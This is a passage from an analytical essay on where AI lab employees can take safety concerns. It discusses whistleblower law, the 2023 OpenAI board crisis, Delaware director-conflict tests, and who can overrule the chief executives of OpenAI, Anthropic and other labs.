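| European Convention on Human Rights | Public | Normally a report to a superior or competent authority | Ineffective channel; likely retaliation; information about the essence of the business | None fixed |
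| UK Employment Rights Act | Prescribed person | No | The matter must fall within the regulator's remit | None fixed |
| UK Employment Rights Act, s. 43G | Press or public | Usually, unless she has told a prescribed person | Fear of harm; likely concealment where no regulator covers the matter | None fixed |
| UK Employment Rights Act, s. 43H | Press or public | No | Exceptionally serious failure | None fixed |
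| California Labor Code, s. 1102.5 | Government agency | No | Reasonable cause to suspect a breach of law | None fixed |
| California SB 53 | Attorney general or federal authority | No | Covered employees only | For anonymous internal reports: monthly updates to the employee, quarterly reports to the board |
| Sarbanes-Oxley, s. 806 | Federal agency or Congress | No | Specified frauds and breaches of SEC rules | Complaint about retaliation within 180 days |
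| Dodd-Frank protection | SEC | No | She must reach the SEC before the retaliation | Usually 6 years to sue |
| SEC rewards, most employees | SEC | No | An internal report can preserve her place in line | 120 days to go to the SEC after reporting internally |
| SEC rewards, compliance and audit staff | SEC | Usually, unless the responsible people already know | Substantial financial injury; obstruction of an investigation | Wait of 120 days |
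| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (pending) | Congress or Justice Department | No | Security weaknesses, federal violations and failures to respond to specific dangers | 6 years to bring a claim |

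## The OpenAI board crisis of November 2023

De George's sequence of internal steps ends with the board of directors. OpenAI's board acted on a serious complaint when it dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, on Friday 17 November 2023. Two senior executives had given directors evidence that Altman deceived his colleagues. By the following Tuesday night he had a deal to return, and three of the four directors who had removed him were due to leave the board.

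### A board with no duty to investors

OpenAI began as a non-profit in 2015 and created a profit-making subsidiary in 2019 to raise capital. The non-profit's board stayed in charge of both. When OpenAI announced Altman's departure, it described the board as "the overall governing body for all OpenAI activities" (OpenAI, 2023). Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to the subsidiary but had no seat on the board and no vote on who ran the company. The directors had a duty to pursue the non-profit's mission but no duty to earn investors a return. The mission was to make sure that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, benefits humanity.

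OpenAI's board appeared well suited to hear an employee's complaint about the chief executive, because three of its six directors worked elsewhere and held no equity in the company. They were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, who worked on AI policy at Georgetown University. The other three were Altman; Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and the board's chair; and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist.

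Removing Altman required four of the board's six votes. The independent directors had three, and Altman and Brockman were unlikely to provide the fourth, so the decision depended on Sutskever. He later testified that he had considered Altman's removal for at least a year, but that it was not feasible until several directors left in quick succession. The board had started 2023 with nine members. Sutskever said he had been waiting for a majority that was "not obviously friendly with Sam".

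### Sutskever's memo and Murati's screenshots

Much of the public detail about the evidence comes from a lawsuit in which Elon Musk accused OpenAI of abandoning its non-profit mission. Musk co-founded OpenAI and left in 2018, and his company xAI competes with it. His lawyers questioned Sutskever under oath on 1 October 2025. *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reproduces part of the testimony.

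The case went to trial in spring 2026. On 18 May an advisory jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted the verdict and dismissed his claims, though an antitrust question remained open, according to SFist's *Federal Jury and Judge Side With OpenAI, Dismissing Elon Musk's Case* (2026). The nine jurors took less than two hours and did not decide whether OpenAI had acted lawfully, as The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'* explains. The verdict therefore does not help determine whose account of November 2023 is right. Musk said he would appeal.

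Sutskever testified that he had discussed Altman with the independent directors before he wrote anything down. Toner also traced the start of the decision to Sutskever in video testimony, according to Fortune (2026). One of the directors, most likely D'Angelo, then asked Sutskever whether he had screenshots, and Sutskever put together a 52-page memo. On its first page, he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", undermining his executives and setting them against each other. Sutskever thought the board should dismiss Altman. He also wrote a separate memo criticising Brockman.

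Most or all of the screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. They included messages between Altman and Brockman, and Murati's review of Altman. One section of the memo alleged that Altman had lied to Murati about a colleague's opinion on the Deployment Safety Board, a joint body with Microsoft that reviewed models before release. The dispute concerned the GPT-4 Turbo model. Another section described "subtle retaliation" after Murati gave Altman feedback.

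Murati gave similar evidence in recorded testimony at the trial. She said that Altman told one person one thing and another the opposite, and that he was at times deceptive with her and others, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). She had given staff a milder account in March 2024, while she still worked for him. She said that she had answered directors' questions about Altman, that he already knew everything she told them, and that she had fought their decision.

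The Mendocino Voice reports that Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley all testified that Altman lied to, misled or deceived them, and that Altman told the court he disagreed. He also denied fostering a "toxic culture of lying" (SiliconANGLE, 2026). When Musk's lawyer suggested that people he had done business with repeatedly called him a liar, Altman replied, "I have heard people say that" (Engadget, *The jury in the OpenAI case has ruled against Elon Musk*).

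Sutskever sent the memo only to the three independent directors. He testified that if Altman had become aware of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear". Sutskever used a form of disappearing email because he worried that the memo would leak. He and Murati were accusing their own superior, so they had good reason to bypass him, and Bok's exceptions would plainly cover them.

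The evidence was uneven. Screenshots show what people wrote, but some of the allegations had passed through several people. The memo claimed that Altman's previous employer, the start-up investor Y Combinator, had pushed him out for similar behaviour. Sutskever heard this from Murati, who was relaying a conversation with another OpenAI executive, Brad Lightcap. He did not check it with Lightcap or speak to the colleague at the centre of the GPT-4 Turbo allegation, and he still did not know whether the model had gone through the safety board. Asked why he hadn't approached the people named in the section on retaliation, he said it had not occurred to him.

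He had, however, suggested in the memo that directors talk to particular colleagues. He did not know whether they had. He testified that second-hand knowledge is "an invitation for further investigation". This is a sensible standard for whistleblowers, who often cannot question witnesses without being identified. It was a problem at OpenAI because the man who passed on the unchecked allegations also cast the deciding vote on them.

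The independent directors had their own reasons to distrust Altman. DeepLearning.AI's *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* summarises an account by *Wall Street Journal* reporter Keach Hagey, who writes that in winter 2022 Altman told the directors the joint safety board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4. Toner asked for the documents and found that the safety board had approved only one.

In a podcast interview that Fortune (2024) covered, Toner added that directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. She said that Altman had not told them he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund and had on several occasions given them inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes.

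### From Friday to Tuesday

On 17 November the directors announced that, after a "deliberative review process", they had found Altman "not consistently candid in his communications with the board". In the statement, which TheWrap's *OpenAI Leadership Shakeup as President Quits After CEO Sam Altman's Removal* quotes, they said this had hindered the board's work but gave no examples. They also removed Brockman as chairman but expected him to stay at the company. He quit that day, and reports of three more departures followed within hours, including that of the director of research, Jakub Pachocki, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023).

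Murati became interim chief executive and almost immediately began working to bring Altman back. On Sunday the directors replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch, according to DeepLearning.AI's *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*. The directors had also considered a merger with Anthropic. Sutskever testified that Anthropic's leaders joined a call over the weekend about merging the two companies and taking over OpenAI's leadership. He did not know which side had approached the other first. He was very unhappy about the idea, but the other directors were "a lot more supportive". The talks soon ended because of practical obstacles that Anthropic raised.

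OpenAI's executives warned the directors that the company would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. By Sutskever's account, Toner answered that it would be consistent. She had an argument, since the company's survival was never its mission, and OpenAI's charter commits it to stop competing with another safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence first, and to help that project instead. But it was disastrous to say this to people whose jobs and savings depended on the company.

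Late on Sunday, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft to run a new AI research team. On Monday, OpenAI's staff published a letter threatening to follow them unless all the directors resigned and reinstated both men. Around 500 people had signed by the morning, and more than 700 of roughly 770 employees by the evening. They wrote that Microsoft had assured them of positions for all of OpenAI's employees. Murati signed first. Sutskever, who was still on the board, also signed and said publicly that he deeply regretted his part in its actions.

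On Tuesday night the directors agreed to bring Altman back as chief executive. Sutskever, McCauley and Toner left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and two new directors joined him: Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary, and Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, who became chairman. Altman and Brockman did not get their board seats back at first, and Altman agreed to an investigation. Microsoft later received a non-voting observer seat.

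### The WilmerHale review

Taylor and Summers interviewed several law firms and chose WilmerHale, whose lawyers Anjan Sahni and Hallie Levin led the work (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Picks WilmerHale Lawyers for Altman Firing Investigation* (2023)). According to OpenAI, the firm examined the events around the dismissal, the management problems that people had raised with the old board, and further issues that the firm itself identified. The firm conducted dozens of interviews and reviewed more than 30,000 documents in three months.

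On 8 March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of WilmerHale's review that supports parts of both sides' accounts. WilmerHale found that the old board had acted within its broad discretion and had stated its reasons accurately on 17 November. It found that the board removed Altman because it had lost trust in him, not because of concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, the company's finances, or statements to investors, customers or business partners. The directors had expected his removal to ease internal management problems and had not foreseen that it would destabilise the company. They had acted quickly, without warning important stakeholders, conducting a full inquiry or letting Altman respond. WilmerHale concluded that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

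Taylor said the new board had unanimously concluded that Altman and Brockman were the right leaders, and Altman rejoined the board. The directors also created an anonymous whistleblower hotline and strengthened the conflict-of-interest policy.

OpenAI did not release the full report, according to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *OpenAI has 'full confidence' in CEO Sam Altman after investigation*. A worried employee would most want to know whether Altman had misled people, and the summary does not settle that. The finding that his conduct did not *require* dismissal could be true whether he was honest throughout or lied several times about fairly small things.

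Staff may also have had trouble telling WilmerHale what they knew. In March 2024 the *Washington Post* reported, citing a person the firm had interviewed, that WilmerHale offered no way to share relevant information confidentially. The online commentary *An OA update* had passed on a similar claim, though only as hearsay. OpenAI says that many employees cooperated. But anyone with damaging evidence about Altman would have been giving it to lawyers hired by the company he was running again, a few months after nearly all of their colleagues had signed a letter demanding his return. A confidential route would have been easy to provide and made the result more convincing.

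Before WilmerHale's investigation was well under way, Simon Gaugush, a former federal prosecutor, told Bloomberg Law that it felt "more like a showpiece" to restore the confidence of investors and employees, though he was guessing about motives (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probe Is WilmerHale Test After College President Debacle* (2023)). Sutskever, whom WilmerHale interviewed, testified that he had no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor and Summers, but that he was too far removed from the investigation to judge its integrity.

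McCauley had joined the board in 2018 feeling "cautiously optimistic" (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). In a May 2024 article for *The Economist*, she and Toner, both by then former directors, wrote that several senior leaders had privately described a toxic culture of lying and behaviour that amounted to psychological abuse. They complained that OpenAI had given few specifics to justify clearing Altman, and concluded that companies cannot reliably govern themselves under pressure to make a profit.

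Altman said he disagreed significantly with Toner's recollection of events. Taylor said he was disappointed that she kept returning to the subject, and cited WilmerHale's finding that the decision to fire Altman was not about safety. He added that more than 95 per cent of employees had asked for Altman's return. He and Summers wrote in *The Economist* that they had found Altman highly forthcoming in six months of almost daily contact.

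Taylor and Summers's own experience of Altman is real evidence, though he had unusually strong reasons to be forthcoming in the months after his reinstatement. The support of 95 per cent of employees is not evidence on this point, because the people who signed the letter had not seen the memo. Toner and McCauley also have an interest, since they lost their board seats over the decision they are defending. Taylor reported WilmerHale's finding correctly, but the finding does not contradict Toner's complaint about safety information. Directors can lose trust in a chief executive partly because he misinforms them about safety reviews, without believing that any particular product is dangerous.

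### Did the channel work?

The board arguably worked as an internal reporting channel. Sutskever and Murati took a complaint about the most powerful person in the company, with documents, to board members who could dismiss him, and they did so within weeks. That met the decision test, and Sutskever also got the decision he wanted, which is rare for whistleblowers.

Hardly anyone else at OpenAI could have used this channel. Sutskever was a director, and the independent directors asked him for the evidence. A junior researcher with the same screenshots would have had no private conversations with D'Angelo, and OpenAI did not create its anonymous hotline until after the crisis. Even Sutskever kept his concern from the board until its membership changed. An employee who could not predict how the directors would vote might have reported to the earlier board, which was friendlier to Altman, and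 he would then have known who had complained about him.

### Secrecy before and after the vote

A second explanation is that the channel was sound and the directors used it badly. Sutskever agreed that the process was rushed, and blamed the board's inexperience "in board matters". The directors called their review deliberative, but WilmerHale found that they had not made a full inquiry. The staff complained in their letter that the directors had never provided written evidence for their allegations, despite many requests. Sutskever also misjudged the staff, whom he had expected not to "feel strongly either way".

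Some secrecy was hard to avoid before the vote. If the directors had interviewed a dozen executives, Altman would probably have heard about it the same day, and he might have tried to change the board first. He had recently had an opportunity to do so, when Toner published an article in October 2023 that criticised OpenAI and praised Anthropic. Altman and Sutskever discussed asking her to leave the board, and Sutskever testified that he supported the idea at one point. If an ally of Altman had replaced her, the six directors would have split three to three.

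After the vote, the directors had much less reason for secrecy, because Altman knew about it and they needed the staff to understand why they had acted. They could not easily have published Murati's screenshots, which would have identified her as the source while she was running the company, and they may have feared a defamation suit. But Toner had checked the GPT-4 approvals herself, so the directors could have described that episode without exposing anyone who had confided in the board. Doing so would also have given Altman a specific charge to answer, which Bok thinks an accuser owes the accused.

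Because of the secrecy, Altman got no hearing and the directors lost their best chance of persuading anyone. A person who reports to a board can help prevent this by marking in advance which evidence the directors may use openly and which would identify her.

### Staff equity and Microsoft's offer

Perhaps no amount of preparation would have helped. OpenAI was about to let employees sell shares at a valuation of around $86 billion, and Altman's dismissal put the sale in doubt. A later account quoted by Slashdot mentions employees who feared losing the chance to sell equity worth millions of dollars. Microsoft supplied the computing power that OpenAI needed and was ready to hire whoever left. The independent directors had no shares, which protected their judgement from financial interest but also meant they were asking everyone else to bear a loss they would not share.

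The directors never lost legal control. Four remained after Altman and Brockman were gone, and when Sutskever changed sides, the other three could still outvote him. They could have refused to resign, but they would then have governed a company with almost no employees, while its former staff did the same work at Microsoft with no non-profit board above them. For directors who cared about safety, this was arguably worse than giving in.

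However, people signed the letter under their own names, after their leaders had signed. Toner said in the podcast interview that staff believed they had to choose between Altman's immediate return and the end of the company, and that many were afraid to oppose him. In *OpenAI #8*, thezvi recounts that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher whom OpenAI dismissed the following spring, has said he was one of the few who did not sign.

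The directors did not try the obvious alternatives, so the claim that no board could have won is too strong. They could have told Microsoft beforehand, chosen an interim chief executive who supported Sam Altman's removal, and on the Friday afternoon given the staff one well-documented example of the conduct they objected to. Each step would have removed some of the pressure on the board, but the share sale and Microsoft's ability to hire the staff would have remained. The decision probably collapsed in five days because the board had prepared poorly. Even with better preparation, the money at stake would probably have made it difficult to sustain.

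### Authority and the power to make a decision last

The directors held formal authority throughout the crisis, but the outcome depended on people who had no vote. Altman said on a podcast that the board had the legal ability to fire him, but that "in practice it didn't quite work", which he called "its own kind of governance failure". At the trial he clarified that the outgoing board had technically fired him, rehired him and appointed a new board, according to California Insider's *Altman testifies in OpenAI trial, fires back at accusations of cofounder Musk*.

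An employee deciding where to take a concern should therefore ask who could undo a decision in her favour, as well as who has the authority to make it. That depends heavily on what she asks for. The OpenAI board could not keep Altman out, but it might still have been able to delay a release by two weeks, which would have needed the cooperation of staff and investors for only that long, whereas a new chief executive needs it for years. If the lab used the two weeks to repeat a failed test, the delay would have served its purpose even if the directors later lost the argument.

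The reversal also left Sutskever and Murati without a considered rejection, even though they had completed the steps test by reaching the board, which nobody inside OpenAI outranked. The directors who gave way on 21 November yielded to a threat and had not re-examined the memo and found it mistaken. A reversal made under threat gives an employee no reason to think her report was wrong. The WilmerHale review came closer to a considered rejection, since the lawyers did examine the evidence. But without their reasons, an employee can't tell whether they found the allegations false, exaggerated, or true but insufficient.

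None of this would have justified sending the memo to a newspaper. Much of the memo was second-hand, it accused named people who had not responded, and a pattern of misleading colleagues falls short of the serious harm that De George required. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities such as OpenAI's non-profit, would have been a better choice because they could have examined the evidence in private and OpenAI's staff could not have forced them to resign.

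One such crisis does not show that reporting a safety concern to a lab's board is pointless today. The directors in November 2023 were judging the chief executive's candour and, according to WilmerHale, never tried to stop a dangerous product against his wishes. OpenAI has since changed its directors, legal structure and reporting channels. But the complaint had advantages that most safety reports lack, including documents from the chief technology officer and an accuser with a vote on the board. A more junior researcher could fare worse even if the board were just as willing to listen.

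The episode of the GPT-4 approvals involved both candour and safety. If Hagey's account is right, the directors were mistaken about which features had passed a safety review until Toner asked for the paperwork. Directors who hear about safety mainly from the chief executive may dismiss a sound report because it conflicts with what he has told them. An employee who takes a safety concern to the board should attach the test results and approval records, so that the directors can check her claim without relying on the chief executive.

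## Conflicted, captured and powerless overseers

OpenAI's directors had the authority to dismiss Sam Altman in 2023, but they were *powerless* to keep him out. Overseers can also fail because they are conflicted or captured. A *conflicted* recipient is accused in the report, gains from the conduct, or depends on someone who is accused or gains. A *captured* body serves the people it should be overseeing. These failures can look the same to the employee, because nothing changes after she reports, but what she should do next depends on which one occurred.

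Suppose a researcher learns that her lab's head of product hid a failed safety test. She should not report this to him, because he would be judging his own case. California's SB 53 similarly lets a developer withhold its quarterly reports from an accused officer. But his conflict gives her no reason to distrust the compliance team or his boss, so she should still report the matter to one of them.

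Capture affects a whole body, even when no member has anything to gain. The lab's head of product might choose the members of a review committee and send them the only tests they see. The members may all be honest and still approve whatever he wants. A second member would probably give the researcher the same answer as the first, so the researcher should go above the committee, to someone who can change its members or get them better information.

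A powerless recipient who fully agrees with a report can't fix the problem, but their agreement is useful evidence that the concern is sound. The independent expert in the earlier example would agree with 80 per cent of sound concerns and 10 per cent of mistaken ones. If an employee was 50 per cent confident in her concern and that expert agrees with it, she should now be about 89 per cent confident. She still has to take the concern to someone with authority, but she has a stronger case.

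### Jan Leike and the Superalignment team

OpenAI's Superalignment team had a famous mandate but too little control over what it needed to carry it out. OpenAI announced the team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, in July 2023 and gave it four years to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. OpenAI promised the team 20 per cent of the computing power the company had secured by the time of the announcement.

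Leike resigned in May 2024, in the same week as Sutskever. He wrote on X that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's priorities for some time. His team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and he thought safety had come second to products. Altman agreed that the company had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it. OpenAI broke up the team and moved its work into other research groups. *Fortune* reported that month, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had never given the team the promised share of computing power and had repeatedly turned down its requests. OpenAI could have argued that it had promised the computing power over four years, of which less than one had passed.

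If a colleague had told Leike in early 2024 that OpenAI was neglecting this research, he would have agreed, but nothing would have changed, because he had already lost the same argument with the people who allocated computing power. Her report would not have met the decision test, and she would have had to go to Altman or the board to get a decision.

People sometimes overstate this case. Superalignment was a research team with no authority over releases. Leike objected to how OpenAI divided a scarce resource, but he did not accuse the company of hiding a particular danger. A company's leaders are entitled to decide how to divide its resources, though they can do it badly.

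### When Delaware shareholders may bypass the board

Conflict is the easiest of these defects to test for, and judges in Delaware have been doing so for decades. Many large American companies, including Anthropic, are incorporated there. If directors harm a company, the right to sue them belongs to the company, and its board normally decides whether to sue. A shareholder who wants to sue on the company's behalf must first ask the board to act, a step called a demand. Courts excuse the demand as futile if too few directors could consider it impartially.

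The leading case began with a plan to let Mark Zuckerberg sell or give away Facebook shares without losing voting control of the company. Shareholders sued, and Facebook abandoned the plan. It had spent $21.8 million on its defence and paid another $68.7 million in the settlement, according to Goodwin's *United Food's “New” Delaware Demand Futility Test* (2021). A union pension fund then sued Zuckerberg and other directors to recover the money for Facebook, without making a demand. In Delaware Supreme Court's *United Food and Commercial Workers Union v. Zuckerberg* (2021), the judges upheld the dismissal of the suit and adopted three questions to ask about each director:

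1. Did the director receive a material personal benefit from the alleged misconduct?
2. Does the director face a substantial likelihood of liability on any of the claims?
3. Does the director lack independence from someone who received such a benefit or faces such liability?

A "yes" to any of these questions disqualifies a director. If at least half the board is disqualified, the shareholder can sue without asking the board first, because the remaining directors could not form a majority in favour of suing.

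The fund lost because the court assessed the directors separately and required specific facts about each. The fund argued, for example, that Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings believed founders should keep control of their companies, and that Netflix did business with Facebook. The court held that sharing Zuckerberg's opinion did not make Hastings dependent on him, and it found the business ties too weak. Hastings is now the lead independent director at Anthropic, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026).

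Carelessness alone rarely disqualifies a director, because Delaware lets a company's charter protect directors from paying damages for it. Holland & Knight (2021) explain that directors with this protection do not face a substantial likelihood of liability for breaching the duty of care.

### A seven-member lab board

Suppose the lab in the earlier example releases its model even though the safeguards blocked only 70 per cent of requests for help with cyberattacks. The chief executive knows this but tells business customers that the model met the 95 per cent requirement. The customers sue, the lab pays them $50 million, and a shareholder wants the lab to recover the money from the chief executive. The lab's charter protects directors from damages for carelessness.

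| Director | Tie | Disqualified? |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | Misled the customers and earned a $5 million bonus for releasing on time | Yes: benefit and liability |
| Chief operating officer | Works for the chief executive, who can dismiss her | Yes: lacks independence |
| Investor | Earned $20 million from a contract that paid out on release | Yes: benefit |
| Professor | Gets most of his research funding from the chief executive's private foundation | Yes: lacks independence |
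| Former regulator | Approved the release without reading the test results | No: careless, but protected |
| Retired general | Plays golf with the chief executive | No: ordinary friendship |
| Software founder | Argues in public that labs should release models quickly | No: shared opinion |

Four of the seven board members are disqualified, so the shareholder can go straight to court. If the professor had other funding, only three would be disqualified, and the shareholder would have to ask the board first. Three disqualified members would be enough on a board of six.

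A researcher who learns of the deception shortly before the release can use the same questions to choose whom to tell. She should leave out the chief executive and the three directors who depend on him or stand to benefit, and write to the general and the software founder. The former regulator is a harder case because she can't lose money over her mistake but would have to admit that she approved the release without reading the results. The researcher can reasonably include her, but should give little weight to a reassuring reply.

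The shareholder analogy fails at the next step. Delaware courts count votes because the whole board decides whether to sue. A warning can help even if it reaches only a minority of directors, since one of them can demand the test results or insist on a meeting. The researcher should therefore tell the three directors who pass the test, even though a shareholder could sue without first making a demand of them. She also gives up less by telling them, because she can still challenge the directors' impartiality if she gets a bad answer, whereas a shareholder who makes a demand concedes that the board is fit to consider it.

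In other ways the rule is too demanding for an employee. A shareholder has lawyers and a limited right to inspect company records, and the loss has usually already happened. The researcher may have a week to act, and she may never find out who funds the professor. But a judge reviews the shareholder's excuse before the case goes ahead. If the researcher wrongly decides that the board is conflicted and publishes what she knows, nobody can correct her in time.

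The Delaware questions also cannot detect capture or powerlessness. Seven directors with no ties to the chief executive would pass even if they knew only what he told them. The independent directors who dismissed Altman would probably have passed too.

### Who can overrule Sam Altman

An employee needs to know who could overrule the chief executive on safety. Since OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, the OpenAI Foundation is meant to have that power, and OpenAI says it can replace the company's directors at any time. The Safety and Security Committee is part of the Foundation's board, where Altman has one of eight seats. The committee's chair is Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University. He attends the company's board meetings and receives the same safety and security information as its directors, and the committee can halt a new AI system that it finds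 dangerous (The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025)).

Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) says the outcome of the restructuring is inherently contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission but substantially better than the company's first proposal, partly because the Foundation can stop the release of a model.

The two boards may still overlap too much. Delaware's attorney general required that, within a year, at least two Foundation directors, including the committee's chair, not sit on the company's board (Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025)). The other six could sit on both. An employee who appeals from the company's board to the Foundation's might therefore be writing mostly to people who have already decided against her. Kolter is the exception and the best person for her to reach.

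Under the agreement that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with OpenAI, the company's directors and the members of its safety committee may consider only its mission when they decide on safety. A director who delayed a release for safety reasons would not have to justify the lost revenue. But the parties could change the agreement. A scholar told Fortune (2026) that if OpenAI's structure made it hard to sell shares to the public at a good price, he would not be surprised to see the company ask the attorneys general to modify the agreement.

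### Who can overrule Dario Amodei

Anthropic's directors have more discretion than OpenAI's. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before it listed its shares, says the directors must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and its public mission. They can therefore weigh the cost of delaying a release against the danger, which OpenAI's directors are not allowed to do. Anthropic does warn investors that it may put other considerations ahead of their returns.

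The Long-Term Benefit Trust can remove the directors it elects, who make up most of the board. Its trustees should have no financial stake in Anthropic, so they are unusually free of conflicts of interest. But they cannot dismiss Dario Amodei, the chief executive, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*. They also have no authority over strategy or daily management, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*. If the trustees thought a release was reckless, they could try to persuade the directors or replace them. That could correct a board that repeatedly ignored safety, but would probably take too long to stop a launch planned for the following week.

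An employee with an urgent concern would do better to go to the directors themselves. In October 2026, the board's safety and risk committee consisted of Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The trust chose both of them.

Trust-appointed directors have not always held a majority. On 7 October 2026, before the listing, *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the forum user loops (2026), counted only three of them, because the fourth seat was vacant. The other three directors were Amodei, his sister Daniela and a director elected by investors. Under the charter then in force, Amodei could break a tie as chief executive, so he could have had the deciding vote on a complaint about his own decision. Filling the fourth seat removes that problem.

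Daniela Amodei is the company's president and chairs its board. If an employee accused her brother of profiting from misconduct, the Delaware questions would probably disqualify them both. They hold two of the seven board seats, well short of half, so the employee should still take the complaint to the other five directors. But Daniela Amodei also sits on the committee that handles board nominations. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to do this work, though it exempts Anthropic because the trust controls the board.

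The seven founders' joint share normally determines who fills the seats that the trust does not fill. Each founder has one vote on how to use it, so Dario Amodei would need at least three of the others to vote with him. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that if the founders cannot reach a majority, the share follows the public shareholders' votes. This spreads power more widely than at a company with one dominant founder, but the founders have worked together for years.

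Investors or insiders might also be able to overrule the trust. *Fortune* reported in June 2026 that a supermajority of investors could terminate it, and loops noted that the trust agreement was not public. After the October filing, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees could together overrule the trust. This could weaken the trust as a check on the founders, but it also gives staff some say they would lack at most companies.

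Mowshowitz also thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Anthropic describes it as a check on how the company develops and deploys AI. The four trustees in late October were a global health executive, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a physicist. They are well qualified to notice when managers evade a question, but a researcher with a technical concern would probably need to bring an expert, such as one of the METR evaluators now working inside the company.

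### Founder control at Meta, xAI and Alphabet

At Meta, nobody can overrule the chief executive for long. Mark Zuckerberg holds about 60 per cent of the votes, according to Webull, and chairs the board. The directors can vote against him, but he can replace them. Shareholder activists raised children's safety at annual meetings for years, and the company resisted them. In August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve such concerns, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. If Zuckerberg has considered and rejected an employee's concern, a letter to the board can work only if the directors change his mind.

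Elon Musk has similar control over xAI, which is now part of his rocket company, SpaceX. The Straits Times reports that SpaceX's recent share offering concentrated power in his hands. If an employee raised a concern about one of Musk's own decisions, Musk would therefore have the final say on it.

Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, have long held a narrow majority of its votes between them, but neither is chief executive. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, reports to Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, who answers to the board. A DeepMind researcher can therefore take a concern above Hassabis, inside the company, to people with the power to stop a release. Those people may be less attached to a particular model than the people who built it, though they also want Google to have competitive products.

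At Meta and xAI, a dominant founder weakens the board. Directors can still catch a mistake he would want to correct, such as a product manager burying a test without his knowledge, but they can't reverse a decision he is determined to keep.

### If every insider owns shares

A defender of the companies could object that this reasoning applies too broadly. Almost everyone at an AI lab owns shares in it, believes in its mission, or both. If that makes a person conflicted, no one inside the lab is fit to receive a report, and any employee can skip the internal channels whenever she likes. She would also be as conflicted as her managers, since she probably owns shares too.

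The Delaware questions avoid most of this problem because they concern a *material* benefit from *the alleged misconduct*. Suppose delaying a release by a month would lower the share price by 1 per cent. A compliance officer with shares worth $200,000 would lose $2,000 on paper, which is unlikely to affect her judgement. A product manager who would lose a $2 million bonus has a much stronger reason to oppose the delay. Owning shares can also be a reason for caution, since a serious accident could cost shareholders far more than a month's delay.

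Founders' conflicts of interest are harder to excuse. Jared Kaplan, who was Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer when it published its whistleblowing policy, held about 242 million shares in September 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. The shares began trading at $111.50, which made his stake worth about $27 billion, and a 1 per cent fall would cost him $270 million. Each founder has pledged to give away 80 per cent of their equity, which would reduce his own loss to $54 million. The pledge is some evidence that money does not drive his decisions, but an employee shouldn't have to rely on it. She can ask to report to someone with less at stake, and Anthropic's current policy requires the company to offer more than one recipient.

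For most reports, an overseer's financial interests matter more than whether they share the lab's beliefs. A manager who thinks the lab should build powerful AI quickly can still see that a model failed a test, and may be especially anxious to fix the problem. The Delaware court was right to distinguish agreeing with someone from depending on him.

The objection does hold for one kind of concern. By Mowshowitz's account, Anthropic's business plan centres on using AI to speed up the development of better AI, and the company claims it will lose to its rivals if this fails. A researcher who thinks the plan is too dangerous will find hardly anyone in authority who considers the question open. She should still raise it, because her colleagues may know of safeguards that she does not. But if someone with authority answers her arguments and keeps the plan, she can go to a regulator without first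 searching the company for a director who doubts its whole strategy.

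## When a further internal report would be futile

An employee may find a director with no stake in her complaint and still expect a letter to him to achieve nothing. The *futility exception* releases her from the internal-first condition when a further internal report has no reasonable prospect of success. The argument for it runs:

1. Employees must report internally so that the organisation can correct the fault, or show the employee that she is mistaken.
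2. In this case, a further internal report has no reasonable prospect of leading to either.
3. An employee need not take a step that cannot serve its purpose.
4. Therefore she need not make the further report.

The second premise requires more than people usually mean when they call a channel futile, which is that nobody there will change the decision. An engineer with no say over a release may still be able to show a researcher that she has misread her test. Until she has asked someone like him, a further report could do some good.

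The third premise conflicts with the view that loyalty requires her to give the company a chance to correct itself, even if it probably won't. That view might justify a harmless gesture, such as sending the board a copy of her letter to a regulator, but it can't justify leaving the public in danger for another month.

An employee who concludes that a further internal report would be futile is excused only from making that report. She still needs good evidence of serious harm, and confidentiality is still a reason to choose a regulator over a newspaper. She is also excused only from reporting to people whose response she can predict. Before the *Challenger* launch, the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly could reasonably give up on his company's managers, but not on Arnold Aldrich at NASA, who had never heard the engineers' objections.

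### How sure the employee must be

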